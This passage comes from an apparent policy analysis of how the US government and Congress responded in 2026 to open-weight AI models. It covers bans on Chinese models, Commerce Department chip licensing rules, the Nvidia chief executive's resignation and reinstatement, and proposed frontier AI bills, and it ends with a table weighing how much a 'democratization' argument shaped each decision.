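The scheme gave closed models the closest scrutiny, although review before release matters more for open models, which are harder to withdraw. Open models were exempt partly for practical reasons, since American ones were weaker and Chinese developers were unlikely to join a voluntary American scheme. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested a political reason in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), saying that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese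 competition. If he is right, officials had adopted part of the democratization argument.

Congress moved towards narrower bans. Zhou describes the China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, which would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's defence bill would forbid the Defense Department to use models from ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. It would also cover models substantially derived from theirs, which could affect many American products because developers who adapt an open model often start from Qwen. Neither measure had become law by mid-October, and neither would stop a private company from using K3 for its private customers.

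In November the Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips. Data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China now need a licence for advanced American chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for such chips in five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, with an exception for many American companies there. It does not regulate weights. In September, Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) had argued that export controls can still work after developers publish weights, but only at the right points in the supply chain.

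The rule could still affect users of open models more than the ban that officials dropped. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes Chinese developers as under pressure from both the chip rules and American companies' defences against distillation. Americans can still download Chinese models, but they will have fewer good ones to choose from if Chinese laboratories can't train strong new models.

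The chip rule was also the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang, according to *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026). Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive a few days earlier, after reports of an affair with a woman whom US intelligence suspected of being a Chinese asset. *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (Slashdot, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that his departure could weaken open models and help OpenAI and Anthropic.

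Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, saying that input from senior government officials had satisfied it that he posed no national security risk. Nolan (2026) reported in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* that Trump took credit for his return. Investigations continue, and in early December members of Congress questioned Huang about whether Nvidia's chips had reached China through another company. He said he had been unaware of any diversion. The episode showed how heavily American open models relied on Nvidia's money and Huang's access to the president, though it has no bearing on whether his argument was sound.

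By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on advanced AI, none of which is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

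Hashim and colleagues describe these powers as depending on how advanced or dangerous a model is, not on whether its weights are open. In practice, the rules would affect open-weight developers differently, because an order to stop a release would have to come before publication. Liability would also be a greater burden for them, especially if it covered versions that other people had modified. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes the opposite, a legal safe harbour for open weights.

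### Which decisions the argument affected

| Decision | Visible effect of the argument | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| The administration drops broad restrictions on Chinese models | Considerable, since officials changed course after companies protested | Fear of higher prices; Xi's planned visit |
| The White House leaves open models out of its reviews | Probably some | The scheme was voluntary; Nvidia staff attended meetings about it |
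| Google and OpenAI sign the letter | Considerable, through public pressure | Signing cost little |
| Moonshot publishes K3's weights | None, since it had set the date before the letter | Attention and outside developers' help |
| Anthropic keeps its weights private | None | Safety concerns and revenue |
| Congress proposes bans for government and military use | None visible | Distrust of Chinese suppliers |
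| The Commerce Department tightens chip rules | None visible | The Nvidia scandal and fear of smuggling |

The argument worked best when officials were deciding what American companies could use, and when large companies made it on behalf of smaller ones. It had little visible effect on decisions about chips and defence. The people the argument is supposed to empower had almost no part in the dispute. In the AI Policy Institute's surveys, more people had favoured restricting powerful open models than publishing them, but companies that opposed restrictions had meetings at the White House.
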